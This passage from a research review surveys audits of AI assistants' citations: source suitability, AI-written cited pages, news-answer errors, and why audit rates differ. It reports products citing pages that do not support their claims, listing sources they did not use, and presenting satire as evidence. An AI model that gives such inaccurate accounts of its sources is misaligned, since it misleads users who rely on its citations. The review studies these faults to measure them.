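### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

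Claude Haiku cited a blog post about exercise after giving blood. Its sentence about dizziness, fatigue and bruising repeated the post almost word for word, so the citation would pass any ordinary support check. It failed only because a fitness app published the post and the question was medical. Seo and colleagues' figures imply that about a third of the citations that passed the fidelity test failed on suitability or alignment.

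The suitability scores came from a table that combines ten subjects with six types of publisher. A discussion forum, for example, gets the top score for programming and the bottom score for medicine. For each subject, a panel of ten specialists rated the combinations independently and largely agreed with the table. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

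This score depends only on the type of publisher, so a doctor's careful blog post fails and an outdated page on a government site passes. The fitness app may well be right about dizziness, so its low score is a reason to look for a better source, not evidence that the claim is false.

No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 had an unsuitable source in only 8.0% of its citations but failed on fidelity in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku had an unsuitable source in 30.1% and failed on fidelity in 12.3%. Official bodies made up 41.8% of GPT-5's citations and 12.8% of Claude Haiku's, while blogs and social media made up 5.3% of GPT-5's and 31.8% of Claude Haiku's. Models from the same company mostly had similar profiles, so the company's search system probably affects the choice of sources more than model size does.

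### AI-written pages and other patterns in source selection

A cited page may itself be the output of a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

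The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers say these are shares of all the pages each product cited, including pages the researchers could not read, so the rates are probably too low.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written test texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed AI-written pages at that rate in the audit and flagged no human-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23%. However, some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, so the actual miss rate may be lower.

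AI-written text can be accurate, and the researchers did not check these pages for errors. The main concern for an agent is whether a page is independent evidence. If a model wrote the page from the same rumour that the agent is checking, citing it adds no evidence. One of the cited sites, factually.co, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and supplied 28 of the pages that Pangram flagged. An agent that cites such a page could present another automated system's conclusion as a source.

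Most of the AI-written pages came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, while 59.1% of sites were cited only once. A designer could review the top 25 sites quickly but would miss most of the AI-written pages. No citations appeared in 8.8% of answers, and this share was highest for health questions, at about one in nine.

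Zhen and colleagues studied four Chinese products, Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They asked 614 questions three times each on the website and in the phone app, and analysed 160,860 citation records. Nearly 40% of the listed citations contributed nothing to the text of the answer. An agent that judges an answer by the length of its source list would therefore overestimate the evidence behind it.

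Conversely, about 13% of the brand mentions in the answers did not match any source cited at the time, and about 71% of the contact details did not appear in the page text the researchers had collected. Some of these details may have come from the models' training data, or the program that collected the pages may have missed them.

Of the factors the researchers tested, the number of cited sources that mentioned a brand best predicted whether the answer would include it. This resembles the models' tendency to treat reprints as confirmation, although popular brands would appear in more sources anyway. The researchers work for a company that studies how brands can become more visible in AI answers, so they focused more on brands than on accuracy.

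### News answers

The largest audit of news answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. They told each product to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, then rated 2,709 answers.

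The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page did not support, or an answer with no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing problems would have been about 18%.

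When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini misquoted a satirical Radio France programme and presented it as factual evidence. Its link for the programme led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. Even with a correct link and an exact quotation, the answer would still have presented satire as reporting.

The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It appears not to have repeated the study by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

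Other groups' tests of news answers in 2026 had very different results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day reports by six regional BBC services. The best systems answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and did 11% to 13% worse when they had to write the answer.

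Three months later, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

### Why the rates differ

A score of over 90% right and a failure rate of 90% can both be correct, because the studies counted different things. The table gives the main figures with the details needed to interpret them:

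| Audit | Products | Date | Questions | Unit counted | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Four generative search engines | 2023 | Varied user questions | Sentence | People | 51.5% fully supported |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten search and research systems | Published April 2026 | 100 research questions | Web address | Link check and archive search | 5.4–18.5% dead, 3.0–13.3% invented |
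| Rao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Published April 2026 | ExpertQA, 32 fields | Web address | Link check | 8.2% dead |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March–April 2026 | 11,200 from Stack Exchange | Citation | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% fail on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity websites | Published May 2026 | 712 on politics, health and environment | Distinct cited page | Pangram | 16% AI-written |
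| Zhen and colleagues | Four Chinese products, web and app | Published July 2026 | 614, focused on brands | Citation | Automatic comparison | Nearly 40% unused in the answer |
| EBU and BBC | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | May–June 2025 | 30 on news | Answer | Journalists | 31% have a significant sourcing problem |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 2,100 from same-day BBC news | Answer | Match with BBC reports | Best systems over 90% right on multiple choice |
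| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Published May 2026 | Elections, among 3,100 on news | Answer | Forum AI | 90% fail on accuracy, bias or sources |

An audit's failure rate can change severalfold depending on whether it counts citations or answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in 13.1% of its citations, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure, because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If citations failed independently, that share would be 1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7, or about 83%. The observed share is lower, probably because failures cluster in some answers and the number of citations varies. The share of answers with at least one failure of any of the three kinds ranged from 71.3% to 96.1% across models. A product that cites more will usually look worse on this per-answer measure, even if each citation is equally reliable.

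Audit results also depend on **the judge and the standard of support**. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the papers they cited existed, but the cited paper fully supported the claim in only 37.4% of citations. Counting partial support raises this to 84.1%. One judging model classified 15.9% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and a second classified 10.6% that way.

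Differences in the questions asked explain much of the contrast between the results of news audits. Suzgun and colleagues asked about facts with one right answer, while in Forum AI's study an answer could fail for bias even if all its facts were right. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

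**Dates and product versions** are hard to separate because companies change their search systems as well as their models. The BBC's own ratings come closest to a repeated test. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the second, but the second study used free versions, which the first apparently did not. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within three months.

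A product may also cite different sources depending on how a user or program accesses it. Zhen and colleagues found that the app and website of the same product shared only about half of their cited sites. Agents usually call a company's API, so the tests by Seo and colleagues better reflect what an agent would receive than an audit of free websites does.

These figures therefore don't show that products got worse between 2023, when 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, and 2026, when 69.4% passed the fidelity test. Even rates of dead links are difficult to compare. Rao and colleagues found that 4.2% of the URLs Gemini 2.5 Pro cited on ExpertQA were dead, while Seo and colleagues could not reach 15.5% of those Gemini 3.1 Pro cited on Stack Exchange questions.

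A designer can best estimate how reliable an agent's citations are by checking a random sample from the agent's own work. If 60 of 200 citations fail, the true failure rate is probably between 24% and 36%. That estimate is more useful than a precise rate measured on somebody else's questions.

### What happens after the answer

All of these audits end when the product returns its answer, so they cannot measure how often another agent acts on a faulty citation. The agent might open the cited page and notice the fault, or ignore the citation because it already has better evidence.

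An audit measures how often answers have a serious citation fault, but not how often an agent relies on the faulty citation or how often a sound one would have changed its action. Suppose 30% of the answers an agent receives have such a fault. If the agent relies on the faulty citation in 20% of those cases, and a sound one would have changed its action in 10% of the cases where it did, the fault affects 0.6% of its actions. If those shares are 90% and 50%, the fault affects 13.5%.

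A faulty citation can also accompany a sound conclusion. When Seo and colleagues asked how much vitamin A fish oil contains, all ten models concluded that standard supplements contain very little. Every citation from GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed on fidelity, while none from Anthropic's two models did. An agent could therefore have verified the shared conclusion from only some of the citations.

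Citation errors can also arise between agents within a single product. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced these errors through three open-source research systems in which one agent coordinates others that search. In the two systems with stronger models, the main error was unsupported claims at the shallower stages and faulty citations at the coordinating agent. In the third, which used a smaller model, agents made unsupported claims at every stage. These cases need different repairs, but an auditor who sees only the finished report cannot tell them apart.

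Measuring how a faulty citation affects the agent that receives it would require the agent's logs, including which pages it opened and what it did next. Researchers could also run each task twice, once with the faulty citation and once with a sound one, and count how often the agent's action changes.
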